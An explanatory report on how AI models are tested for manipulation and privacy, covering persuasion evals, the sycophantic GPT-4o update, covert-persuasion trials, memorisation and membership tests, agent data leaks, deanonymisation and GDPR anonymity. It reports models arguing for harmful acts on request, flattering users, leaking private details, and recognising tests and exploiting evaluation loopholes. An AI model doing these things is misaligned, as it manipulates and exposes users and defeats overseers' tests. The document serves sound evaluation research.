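FAR.AI, a research organisation that Kowal and colleagues work with, created the Attempt-to-Persuade Eval in 2025. The test measures whether a model tries to persuade a user of a statement when instructed to. The statements range from harmless ones, such as that cake is better than pie, to support for terrorism or child abuse. In the first round, in August 2025, leading models that would refuse to help with a crime often agreed to persuade someone else to commit one. Even the most cautious of four well-known models tried to persuade the user in about a quarter of the clearly harmful cases.

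When the researchers repeated the test in February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for clearly harmful acts. They also refused 15% to 20% of requests to promote conspiracy theories or argue for undermining human control, which earlier models had hardly ever refused.

Gemini 3 Pro complied in about 90% of clearly harmful cases, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it was set to reason only briefly before answering. With more reasoning, its rate fell to about 25%, lower than the older model's. Changing the instructions had a smaller effect. When the researchers removed a sentence describing the task as research and another urging the model to try its hardest, Gemini 3 Pro still complied 75% of the time.

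By contrast, Google's outside testers had found a low overall rate of overtly harmful responses when they sent an early version of Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy. Both results could be right, because FAR.AI directly ordered the model to persuade, and a large set of prompts with few such orders would produce a much lower average. A buyer who saw only one result could badly misjudge the model.

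FAR.AI's test doesn't measure whether people are persuaded. The researchers say they can't ethically test whether a model's arguments for terrorism would convince anyone. The test also doesn't distinguish honest arguments from manipulative ones, or show what a model does when nobody has told it to persuade. A shopping assistant that invents deadlines to pressure customers could get a perfect score. A result near zero supports the narrower claim that the model refuses requests to argue for serious crimes.

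### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that manipulated users in a way its tests did not check for. The update made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The fault came from training. OpenAI trains its models by rewarding some answers more than others, and for this update it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The new reward and several other changes had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

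OpenAI put the update through several kinds of checks:

| Check | What it covered | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Results generally looked good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus subjects such as suicide and health | No problem that stopped the release |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the new model |
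| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt to use | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |

None of the checks that could stop a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk and was researching emotional reliance. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, links to a randomised trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had run on the psychological effects of chatbots. But none of this work had become part of the release process.

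OpenAI then had to choose between good scores and a few experts' unease, and it released the update because users in the trial had liked it. Their approval was weak evidence about manipulation, because some people will rate a model more highly if it flatters them. In its first explanation, which the forum post quotes, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

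OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had enough evidence of a problem to change the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to block releases over problems in areas such as deception and personality, even when the only evidence was experts' judgement, and planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early.

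The fault that the tests missed became clear within days of real use, but only because the change was sudden and obvious. A smaller increase in flattery might have gone unnoticed for months. The added tests are a clear improvement, but they will catch a repeat of this fault more reliably than a new one, which is one reason human testers remain useful.

### Evidence that the effects are large

A short, factual argument can have a surprisingly strong effect, though few people would call it manipulative. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a political position before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes.

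In the first experiment, AI moved opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for elite competitive debaters and 4.7 for ordinary people. The debaters chose the topics and had paid time to prepare. In another experiment, professional fundraisers and an AI model asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, the fundraisers raised an average of 6.6p more per person and the AI raised 21.3p more.

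The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The limit also reduced the average number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

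False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants were very poor at telling when their partner was making things up. This is a problem for propensity tests because the eight tactics that Akbulut and colleagues counted don't include false statements of fact, unless they fit another category such as a false promise. A model could stop using fear and guilt and still mislead people with invented statistics. Testers who look for manipulation should therefore check the model's facts as well as its tone.

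When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They also detected no effect on donations after about four and a half months.

### Evidence that the effects are small

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, every participant had agreed to a conversation about an assigned topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose what to talk about. They built a chatbot and recruited registered voters from three American states. After four weeks, they assigned 3,160 of these voters to different versions of the chatbot for another eight weeks.

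One version secretly argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. After eight weeks, it had shifted opinions by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Another group used the ordinary version and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation, which shifted opinions by 0.49 points. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, votes shifted by 1 percentage point in the first group and 21 in the second.

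The covert version's main difficulty was finding an opening. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Even among people who did encounter its arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.09 points. Users were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

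The comparison may understate the covert version's effect. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, but some users of the covert version had last seen its arguments weeks earlier. Among users who had an opening for the topic in the last day, the covert version's effect was about three times its overall average. If the open conversation's effect faded as much as the effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, it would shrink to about 0.07 points within a year, close to the covert version's 0.05.

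Velez and colleagues used deliberately subtle instructions and tested only one political issue, so a company that trained its model to persuade might have a larger effect. But their result is good evidence that a laboratory persuasion test can greatly overstate a model's effect in ordinary use. According to Anthropic figures they cite, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 were about elections or voting.

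This reassurance doesn't extend to personal advice. Someone who asks a chatbot every night whether to leave a partner raises the subject unprompted, which gives the model regular opportunities to influence the decision. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a main focus of its safety work.

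Records of real conversations can reveal possible dependence or distorted judgement, but they rarely show the cause. In the logs that Florida cites against OpenAI, ChatGPT kept agreeing with one man, but the logs can't show what he would have believed without it. To test whether a model causes such effects, a developer could randomly assign users to two versions of it for several months, then compare how often each group checks the model's advice or consults other people.

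Such a trial would have to be large. If 1 in 1,000 users became seriously dependent on the old version and half as many on the new one, the developer would need about 47,000 users of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A company with hundreds of millions of users could manage that, but few outside researchers could.

### Where does persuasion become manipulation?

Even a large trial can't show that a model is less manipulative unless people agree on what counts as manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues count influence as manipulation only if it deliberately bypasses a person's reasoning, and they require rational persuasion to be open about its goals.

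The definition is reasonable, but borderline cases are easy to find. The researchers count an appeal to fear as manipulative only if it exaggerates or invents a danger, so a true warning that smoking causes cancer doesn't qualify. A grader therefore has to know the facts as well as recognise the tone. Long lists of facts are also hard to classify. They may give people more to think about, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing any of them, as Hackenburg and colleagues suggest.

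Both versions of the model in Google's experiments also had hidden goals, so even the version instructed not to deceive fell short of rational persuasion by the researchers' definition. The GPT-4o update might not count as manipulation if the word requires intent, since OpenAI did not intend the model to flatter users. Users had the same experience either way, so the effect on people is a better criterion for a safety test than intent.

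The measure of efficacy avoids these disputes by counting every change of opinion, whatever caused it. But a model can then score lower simply by giving worse explanations. A chatbot that explains the evidence for vaccines less clearly than its predecessor, and so changes fewer minds, would score lower without being any less manipulative.

One way to separate the two is to give people better information afterwards and see whether they change their minds. Suppose an insurer assigns 2,000 customers to its old sales assistant and 2,000 to a new one. The next day it shows all of them a neutral comparison of its policies and lets them switch free of charge. If 12% of the old assistant's customers switch and 8% of the new one's do, the insurer has fairly good evidence that the new assistant leads fewer people into choices they regret. The true reduction is probably between 2.1 and 5.9 percentage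 points. The insurer should also publish how often each assistant used manipulative tactics or made false claims, since some customers will be too convinced to reconsider.

### What researchers can't ethically test

An insurance trial is acceptable because the customers can undo any harm. Researchers can't deliberately expose people to serious harm, so Akbulut and colleagues invented the funds, food supplements and civic groups in their experiments, and put only a few dollars of each person's bonus at stake. At the end, participants watched a video explaining the deception and had to pass a quiz about it. These precautions protect participants, but they also mean the experiments can't show what a model could do to someone about to invest their savings.

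The people most at risk from manipulation are hard to include in tests. A person in a mental health crisis may be especially easy to influence, but no ethics committee should let a researcher try to manipulate them. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google says it is looking for ethical ways to test persuasion about deeply held personal beliefs, where people may be more susceptible. It also warns that results from a controlled setting don't necessarily predict real-world behaviour.

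Developers can test the most dangerous cases with simulated users, but this shows only which tactics the model uses. To learn how it affects vulnerable people, they have to rely on complaints, reports from doctors and families, and monitoring after release. A trial showing that a new sales assistant leads fewer customers to buy insurance they regret doesn't show that the same model is safe for a lonely teenager who talks to it every night.

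## Can tests show that a model keeps personal data private?

Privacy is in one respect easier to test than manipulation, because a tester who plants a secret knows exactly what would count as a leak. But personal data can leak in three ways, and each needs its own test:

| Leak | Example | How testers look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised training data | A model recites a patient's phone number from a web page in its training data | They plant marker texts in the training data, or check whether the model can continue real passages |
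| Information passed to the wrong person | An assistant with access to its user's calendar mentions a therapy appointment to the user's manager | They give the assistant invented private details and a task, then read the messages it sends |
| Inferred facts | A model works out who wrote an anonymous post from hints about the author's job and town | They ask about people whose identity they already know |

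Researchers have concentrated on the first kind of leak. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, examined 1,322 privacy papers from leading conferences over the past decade. About 92% dealt with memorisation or with protecting chats from direct exposure, such as a breach at the provider. Fewer than 8% dealt with leaks through AI agents, inference, or gathering scattered public facts. A company that follows common research practice may therefore test for only one of the three kinds of leak.

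### Memorised or guessed?

In the simplest test for memorisation, testers give a model the start of a passage from its training data and check whether it continues the passage word for word. If the output contains personal data, they have to compare it with the training data. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) points out that a model asked for an email address will almost always write something that looks like one, whether or not the address exists.

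A model that produces a real email address may have guessed it. If a prompt mentions Ana Silva and her employer's website, a model can work out her likely address without having seen it. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 32 languages. Given the text that came before each item in the training data, the largest model tested correctly completed 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. Most of these successes came when the prompt already contained much of the answer, such as a fax number that differed from the phone number by one or two digits. Without such clues, the success rate fell to almost zero in every language.

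Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier tests greatly overestimated memorisation. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) argues the opposite, that models memorise personal information and that a malicious person can obtain it without a complex attack. Both studies used older open models. A model that correctly guesses someone's address can harm them as much as one that memorised it, but deleting the address from the training data wouldn't prevent the guess.

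Safeguards can also hide memorisation from testers. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues recovered training data that ChatGPT did not reveal in its ordinary behaviour. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that four leading commercial models from 2025 could still reproduce memorised passages of books despite their safeguards, in some cases at great length. A private person's address would probably be harder to recover, because famous books appear many times in training data, which makes memorisation more likely. But a model's refusal to recite a text is still weak evidence that the model hasn't memorised it.

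### Planting a secret

Developers rarely know which private details their training data contains, or which would be easiest to extract. They can instead plant invented records in the data, known as canaries, each containing a secret such as a four-digit code. After training, they try to recover the codes from the model.

Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, used a measure that can detect a code even if the model never writes it out. They ranked all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model gave them. If the true code has rank *r*, its exposure is

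log₂(10,000) − log₂(*r*)

A code that ranks first has an exposure of 13.3, and one that ranks 100th has 6.6. A code in the middle of the ranking has an exposure of 1, which is no sign of memorisation.

The researchers, who work at OpenAI, found that the result depended heavily on how they planted the codes. In one task, the model learned to rewrite rough emails as formal ones. If the rough email already contained the code, the model learned to copy it and barely memorised it, even after many repetitions. If the code appeared only in the finished email, the model could memorise it after a few repetitions. The model also memorised codes more strongly when they appeared late in training.

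A canary's exposure also depended on how often the other canaries appeared. Codes that appeared only twice had an exposure well above chance when the training data also contained codes repeated up to 64 times, but about at chance when every code appeared twice.

A developer could therefore report almost no memorisation because it planted its codes early and left them visible in the input. Schwarzschild and colleagues warn that low risk in one such test is not enough evidence of low risk in another. They recommend testing with the code visible, hidden and replaced by a different one, and varying when the codes appear in training. Their experiments covered only fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, so the effects could differ in a model's original training.

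### Can anyone tell whether a record was in the training data?

A membership test tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The answer can be sensitive even if the model never reveals the record. If a hospital trains a model only on the records of its HIV patients, anyone who learns that a man's record was included also learns his diagnosis.

These tests work because a model tends to give a higher probability to text it was trained on. In the strongest tests, researchers train many comparison models, some with a given record and some without it, and check which group the tested model resembles more.

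Researchers usually report a score called the AUC, which is the chance that the test ranks a random record from the training data above a random record from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

Some studies reported scores of around 0.8 on large language models, but they compared older texts from the training data with texts written after it was collected. A test could do well just by recognising newer writing. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) avoided this by drawing both groups at random from the same collection. They trained over 4,000 comparison models, with up to a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Under typical training conditions, the AUC stayed below 0.7. Repetition made records easier to detect. When the training of one small model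 made two passes over half the data instead of one pass over all of it, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74.

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried 18 membership tests on models of up to 32 billion parameters whose training data is public. They compared texts from the training data with texts outside it, matching the two groups for wording and, where possible, for date and quality. To check the match, they trained a simple program to separate the groups without using the language model, and it did no better than chance. The best membership tests had an average AUC of 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the groups, scores moved by as much as 0.42. With a rise that large, random guessing would score 0.92 and look like an excellent test.

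A low AUC may mean that the model leaks little about individual records or that the test is weak. A low AUC can also hide serious leaks, because AUC is an average. A test that identifies one member in ten with certainty and does no better than chance on the rest has an AUC of only 0.55, but the members it identifies have no protection. Testers should therefore also report how many members the test identifies when it wrongly flags only 1% of non-members.

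A membership test can't replace an attempt to extract text. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between the records their membership test identified and those they could extract.

### At least this much, at most that much

A privacy audit combines canaries with a membership test. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues at Google, 2026) describes a standard design with two sets of similar canaries. The auditor adds one set to the training data, keeps the other out, and measures how well the test tells them apart. The researchers used 3,000 canaries in each set and had a language model write them in an unusual but mostly readable style, because unusual records are easier to identify and give a better idea of the worst case.

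A successful audit shows that a model leaks at least a certain amount of personal data, but an unsuccessful one can't rule out a larger leak, because someone may later invent a better test. To prove an upper limit on the leak, a developer needs differential privacy, a training method that mathematically limits how much any one record can affect the resulting model.

A training method *M* is differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets *D* and *D*′ and every set of outcomes *S*,

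P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

The symbols have the following meanings:

- ***M*** is the whole training process. It includes random noise, so the same data can produce different models.
- ***D* and *D*′** are two sets of training data that differ in one record, for example with and without Maria's email.
- ***S*** is any set of possible outcomes. It could be all the models that would lead a certain test to conclude that Maria's email was in the training data.
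- **P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*]** is the chance that training on *D* produces one of those outcomes.
- ***ε* (epsilon)** limits how far apart the two chances can be. The number e is about 2.718, so if *ε* is 1, one chance can be at most about 2.7 times the other. If *ε* is 0, they must be equal.
- ***δ* (delta)** is a tiny extra allowance that lets very unlikely outcomes exceed this ratio.

Because the inequality holds for every *S*, it covers every possible test, including those that nobody has invented yet.

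An audit uses the same inequality to calculate a lower bound on *ε* from test results. Suppose a membership test correctly identifies 10% of the canaries in the training data and wrongly flags 1% of those outside it. If *δ* is zero, then 0.10 ≤ e^*ε* × 0.01, so e^*ε* must be at least 10 and *ε* must be at least ln 10, or about 2.3.

That figure ignores sampling error. With 1,000 canaries in each set, the test would have identified 100 members and raised 10 false alarms. The true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 8.2%, and the true false-alarm rate as high as 1.8%. If the results for different canaries are independent, the auditor can be confident only that *ε* is at least about 1.5.

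The inequality also gives the highest success rate that any test could have if it raises false alarms on 1% of non-members:

| *ε* (with *δ* = 0) | Largest share of members a test could identify |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 5 | 99% |

For *ε* = 5, multiplying 1% by e⁵ gives more than 100%, so the 99% limit comes instead from applying the definition to the cases in which the test reports a non-member. The actual leak may be far smaller than these limits, but a company that advertises "differential privacy" without stating *ε* has promised very little.

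### VaultGemma

Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, with differential privacy from the start. At each training step, the developers limited how much any one example could change the model and added random noise. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) state a guarantee of *ε* ≤ 2.0 and *δ* ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words.

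With that guarantee, no test with a 1% false-alarm rate should identify more than about 7.4% of the sequences in the training data. If a large audit reliably identified 10%, the guarantee would be wrong, perhaps because of a programming mistake. Audits are therefore useful even when a developer has a mathematical proof.

Sinha and colleagues also gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages. It never reproduced the next 50, even approximately, whereas every earlier Gemma model they compared showed some memorisation. By the rule of three, this result puts the memorisation rate for similar prompts below about 3 in a million, but the mathematical guarantee also covers other prompts.

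This protection greatly reduced the model's quality. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11.2%, while Gemma 3, an ordinary model of the same size, scored 39.8%. Gemma 3's newer training methods may explain part of that gap. GPT-2, a slightly larger model from 2019, scored 6.0%. Sinha and colleagues estimate that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier.

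The guarantee also leaves several things uncovered:

- **Repeated text.** The training data could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. For a sequence that appears twice, *ε* doubles to 4, and the limit in the example above rises from 7.4% to about 55%. With seven copies, the guarantee gives almost no protection.
- **People who appear in many documents.** The guarantee protects each sequence, but one person's details may be spread over hundreds. A model can learn that a politician is ill if many people have written about it.
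- **Later training.** If a company fine-tunes VaultGemma on its customers' emails by ordinary methods, the guarantee doesn't cover those emails.
- **Anything the model receives in use**, such as a user's messages or files.

Some developers apply differential privacy only when they fine-tune a model. Sinha and colleagues warn that this can create a "false sense of security", because the model may already have memorised personal data from its original training.

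### Assistants that tell the wrong person

An assistant can leak a user's secrets without memorising them in training. It may read them in an inbox or keep them from an earlier conversation, then include them in a message to somebody else. Researchers often judge such cases by contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that information should move only in ways that fit the setting it came from. A doctor can properly share a patient's diagnosis with a specialist but not with the patient's landlord, so testers need to check who receives a diagnosis, not just how often a model mentions it.

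Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, tested 15 AI agents in 117 scenarios based on everyday requests. In one, a user asks an agent to send a colleague the list of office supplies, and the agent includes personal items from the same shopping list. On average, the agents leaked something in 67.9% of scenarios:

| Agent | Included everything required | Leaked something private | Declined the task |
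|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 13.7% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 52.1% | 60.7% | 6.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 78.6% | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 98.3% | 0.0% |

Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both completed most of their assigned tasks, but one leaked data about seven times as often as the other. A buyer therefore can't infer from an agent's competence that it will keep data private.

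The researchers used an automated search to find scenarios in which other models leaked, so the test is deliberately hard. Its percentages are more useful for comparing agents, and are not estimates of how often agents leak in real use. Refusals complicate the comparison. Another agent leaked in only 18.8% of scenarios, but it declined 41.9% of the tasks and leaked in 32.4% of those it attempted.

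Three simple measures each cut the leak rate in attempted tasks by 33 to 36 percentage points, and the agents also included more of the required information.

Giving a model memory can also make it leak private data. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) tested one language model with several memory systems on 729 message-writing tasks. The model leaked private details in 58% to 72% of tasks with memory and 3% without it, but only 34% of its answers without memory were helpful.

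The researchers then added a filter to the memory system with the fewest leaks. A second model checked each memory and withheld sensitive ones unless the task clearly needed them. The share of tasks with a leak fell from 57.6% to 31.8%, and the share of helpful answers fell only from 74.9% to 70.1%. The filter is worth the small loss in helpfulness, but the assistant is still far from private because it leaks data in almost a third of these tasks.

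Deletion was also unreliable. When a user asked the assistant to forget a fact, the best system succeeded in 47 of 100 cases, the next best in 19, and the other three in none. Corrections worked at most 3.7% of the time, partly because the test counted an answer as wrong if it gave both the old fact and the new one. Even in its 47 successes, the best system hid the memory from searches but kept it in a log, so a test that only questions the assistant would wrongly suggest that the data is gone. These figures come from one run of each system, and different settings could change them.

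Short tests can understate how much personal data a model leaks, because leaks accumulate. *It Takes Two* (2026) followed a small model through a series of tasks that drew on the same user's details. After 48 tasks, it had leaked about 26% of the details at least once. A test of one task per user would have missed most of this growth. The same model with extra privacy training stayed below 5%.

Many tests clear the agent's memory after each task. According to *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026), such tests can't detect a customer service agent that looks up one customer's bank balance and later mentions it to another customer. Deployers should run tasks for several fictional customers in a row without clearing the agent's memory.

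Testers should repeat privacy tests after fine-tuning, even when the new training data looks harmless. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that training a model to be more helpful can make it add private details where they don't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

### Facts that nobody disclosed

A model can also expose people by combining clues that each seem harmless. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed the direct identifiers from the profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their accounts to their real names. An AI agent with web access correctly identified 226 of them (67%) and named the wrong person in 25 cases. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

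People who link a forum account to their real name have probably made little effort to stay anonymous, so the agent would identify fewer users who try to hide. The researchers deliberately did not test it on Hacker News users who were really anonymous, but they tried it on published interviews with 33 scientists whose names had been removed. They judged that it correctly identified 9 of them.

Neither a memorisation test nor differential privacy can rule out this kind of leak, because the agent finds the clues in what people have posted. A developer can measure how often its model agrees to identify someone and how often the identification is correct. The developer should report refusals separately from failed attempts, since a model that refuses may still be able to identify the person if someone gets past its safeguards.

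### When is a model anonymous under European law?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data but not to anonymous data, so a developer can share an anonymous model without applying the GDPR to the model itself. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy authorities, explained in Opinion 28/2024 when a model counts as anonymous. According to IAPP's *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*, the board said that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous", so authorities have to decide case by case.

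A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could obtain personal data about the people in its training data, either by extracting it directly from the model or through queries. This includes "probabilistic" extraction and data that a user obtains by accident, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *EDPB Publishes Opinion on Processing of Personal Data*. A model designed to provide information about people in its training data can't count as anonymous.

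Tests are part of the evidence a developer can offer that a model keeps personal data private. The EDPB (2025) lists resistance to several kinds of attack, including membership tests and attempts to make the model repeat or reconstruct its training data. It also considers how the developer selected the data, trained the model and documented its work.

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, published more practical guidance in July 2025, as Bouguettaya reports in *France*. The English version, *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), says that most developers who train a model on personal data will have to test it against attacks. To call the model anonymous, they must show that the likelihood of extracting personal data by any means someone is reasonably likely to use is "insignificant". Which means are reasonably likely to be used depends on cost, time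 and technology, including technology still in development.

The CNIL advises developers to start with easy attacks and move on to harder ones. If an easy attack succeeds, they can stop and assume that all the training data is equally exposed, or keep testing to learn which data is most at risk. For example, a hospital might find that simple queries extract public web data from its model but not patients' records. It would then need harder tests to judge how well the model protects the records.

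A company may be able to build a product whose use falls outside the GDPR even if the underlying model isn't anonymous. To do so, it must prevent users from reaching the model directly and must always test the finished product against attacks.

Tests can't fully establish what this standard requires. The CNIL notes that a model that resists one technique may not resist another, and that a quick test can prove memorisation but can't rule it out. Neither authority has said what probability counts as insignificant. Suppose a model's training data contains one private detail about each of 50 million people. A developer tests a random million of those details and finds no leaks. By the rule of three, the leak rate could still be as high as 3 in a million at 95% confidence, which would affect 150 people. This limit applies only to the kind of prompt the developer used.

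Differential privacy comes closer than testing to what the law requires, because it limits what any attack can reveal, including future attacks. But the CNIL mentions only "acceptable levels" of it and doesn't say how low *ε* must be. VaultGemma's guarantee also applies to sequences of text rather than to the people the GDPR protects.

Anonymity also concerns only training data. An assistant that remembers what its user tells it is plainly handling personal data. The GDPR restricts using such data for purposes incompatible with the original one, but *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) argues that this rule covers only part of the harm when an assistant carries information from one setting into another.

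Better tools may make the tests easier to compare. CNIL's *PANAME* describes an 18-month project in which the CNIL, France's cybersecurity agency and two other partners are working on shared software for privacy tests. But attacks will improve too, so the CNIL tells developers to check regularly whether their conclusions still hold.

If someone later extracts personal data from a supposedly anonymous model, the developer may have to notify the CNIL within 72 hours. The developer is not necessarily at fault if it tested the model properly, documented the results, could not have foreseen the new attack and responded correctly. In serious cases, the CNIL can still require the developer to retrain the model or withdraw it.

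## Why do models that passed still fail, and what makes the evidence stronger?

A better attack can overturn the result of even a careful privacy test. Models that passed also fail for more ordinary reasons, such as customers using them in ways nobody tested or developers changing them after the test. Each cause has a partial remedy that makes the evidence stronger.

### Use goes beyond the test

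If a bank tests its chatbot only on single questions in English, a clean result doesn't show how the chatbot behaves when a customer talks to it in Tamil for an hour. It also doesn't cover the chatbot's memory of what she told it last month, or an account lookup tool that the testers never connected.

CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated China's standard, held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024 and published its conclusions the following year. It found that most red-teaming exercises test a model on its own. But an app built on a language model may exchange data with a search engine or a weather service, and testing only the model can't reveal faults that arise from that exchange. CSET suggests testing whole systems, though it concedes this is difficult.

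Testing AI agents is also expensive, as Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, said in October 2026. She added that the software around a model can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). A deployer that replaces this software may therefore need to test the agent again even if the model stays the same.

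CSET also suggests controlled releases, in which a small group uses the product before everyone else. If 10,000 volunteers each have five conversations a day for a week, they produce 350,000 conversations, and a fault that appears once in 100,000 has a 97% chance of appearing at least once. But users have to notice the fault and report it. If they report only one failure in 50, the company has about a 7% chance of receiving any report. Volunteers may also like the fault, as users did in OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o update.

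After release, a company can check a random sample of real conversations. People can't read enough of them to find rare failures, so a model usually has to sort them first. Suppose 1 in every 10,000 conversations contains a failure, and the model catches 90% of the failures but wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. In a million conversations, it will flag about 90 failures and 10,000 harmless conversations. Staff will have to read more than 100 flagged conversations for each failure they find, and they will see customers' private messages as they read.

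Incident reports from users cost less. They work well for catching failures people can see, such as a stranger's address in a reply, but badly for catching bias and manipulation. A woman rejected by a hiring tool can't see how it treated a man with the same CV, and a customer who believes an invented deadline has no reason to complain. A company that receives few complaints about bias has therefore learned little about how biased its product is.

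### The product changes after the test

CSET describes red-teaming results as a "snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions". If the developer later retrains the model, rewrites its system prompt or adjusts its filters, the change can bring back an old fault or introduce a new one.

The obvious remedy is to test every version and put an expiry date on every claim. A company might write, "In September 2026 we tested version 4.2, with its standard filters, on English CVs. This result expires on 31 March 2027, or earlier if we change the model, its instructions or its filters." A buyer who reads this in May 2027 knows to ask for a newer result.

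Few companies could repeat a full exercise for every small change. The JobStreet test took the testing firm 40 working days, and some products change every week. A company can instead run a short set of automated tests after each change and keep the full exercise for major ones. But frequent testing brings false alarms. If the automated set has 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 64% of runs on a sound product will raise at least one. Staff who see false alarms most weeks may start to ignore the alarms.

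Testing with and without safeguards, as CSET and Microsoft both recommend, also shows which part of the product prevents failures. Suppose a customer service chatbot reveals another customer's data in 1 of 500 attempts with its filter and in 150 of 500 without it. The filter provides nearly all the protection, so even a small change to it calls for a thorough new test. If the chatbot had leaked data in only 2 of 500 attempts without the filter, the same change would be much less worrying.

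Expiry dates only work if deployers learn when a model changes. A deployer that uses a model over the internet may not know that the developer has updated it, so its contract should require notice of changes, or at least let it stay on a fixed version while it tests the new one.

### The model has seen the questions

Once a developer publishes a test set, its questions can end up in later models' training data. This can happen by accident, because developers collect training text from the web, where people discuss and copy popular benchmarks. A model trained on those questions may answer them well without behaving any better on similar ones.

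An outside body can keep a second set of questions private. If the same people write both sets by the same procedure, the difference between the two scores shows how much the public score overstates the model's performance. Suppose a model gives a biased answer to 10 of 500 public questions and 45 of 500 private ones. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, so customers should plan for a rate of biased answers closer to 9% than 2%.

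Testers usually have to send the questions in a private test set to the developer's computers, where the developer could record them, so the set becomes less private each time someone uses it. Secrecy also prevents other researchers from noticing ambiguous, repetitive or badly graded questions. The outside body could publish each set when it retires it, so others could check the old questions while the new ones stay secret, but it would then have to pay for a steady supply of new questions.

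### The test was recognisable or too short

Models increasingly tell tests apart from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review by more than 100 experts. Persistent attackers also often succeed where a short red-teaming exercise found no weaknesses.

Companies should therefore state how many people tested the model, for how long and with what access. Customers could then see whether "no failures found" came after an afternoon of testing or three months. But a weak team can spend three months looking in the wrong place. A positive control, such as a model with a planted fault, gives a better idea of the team's skill.

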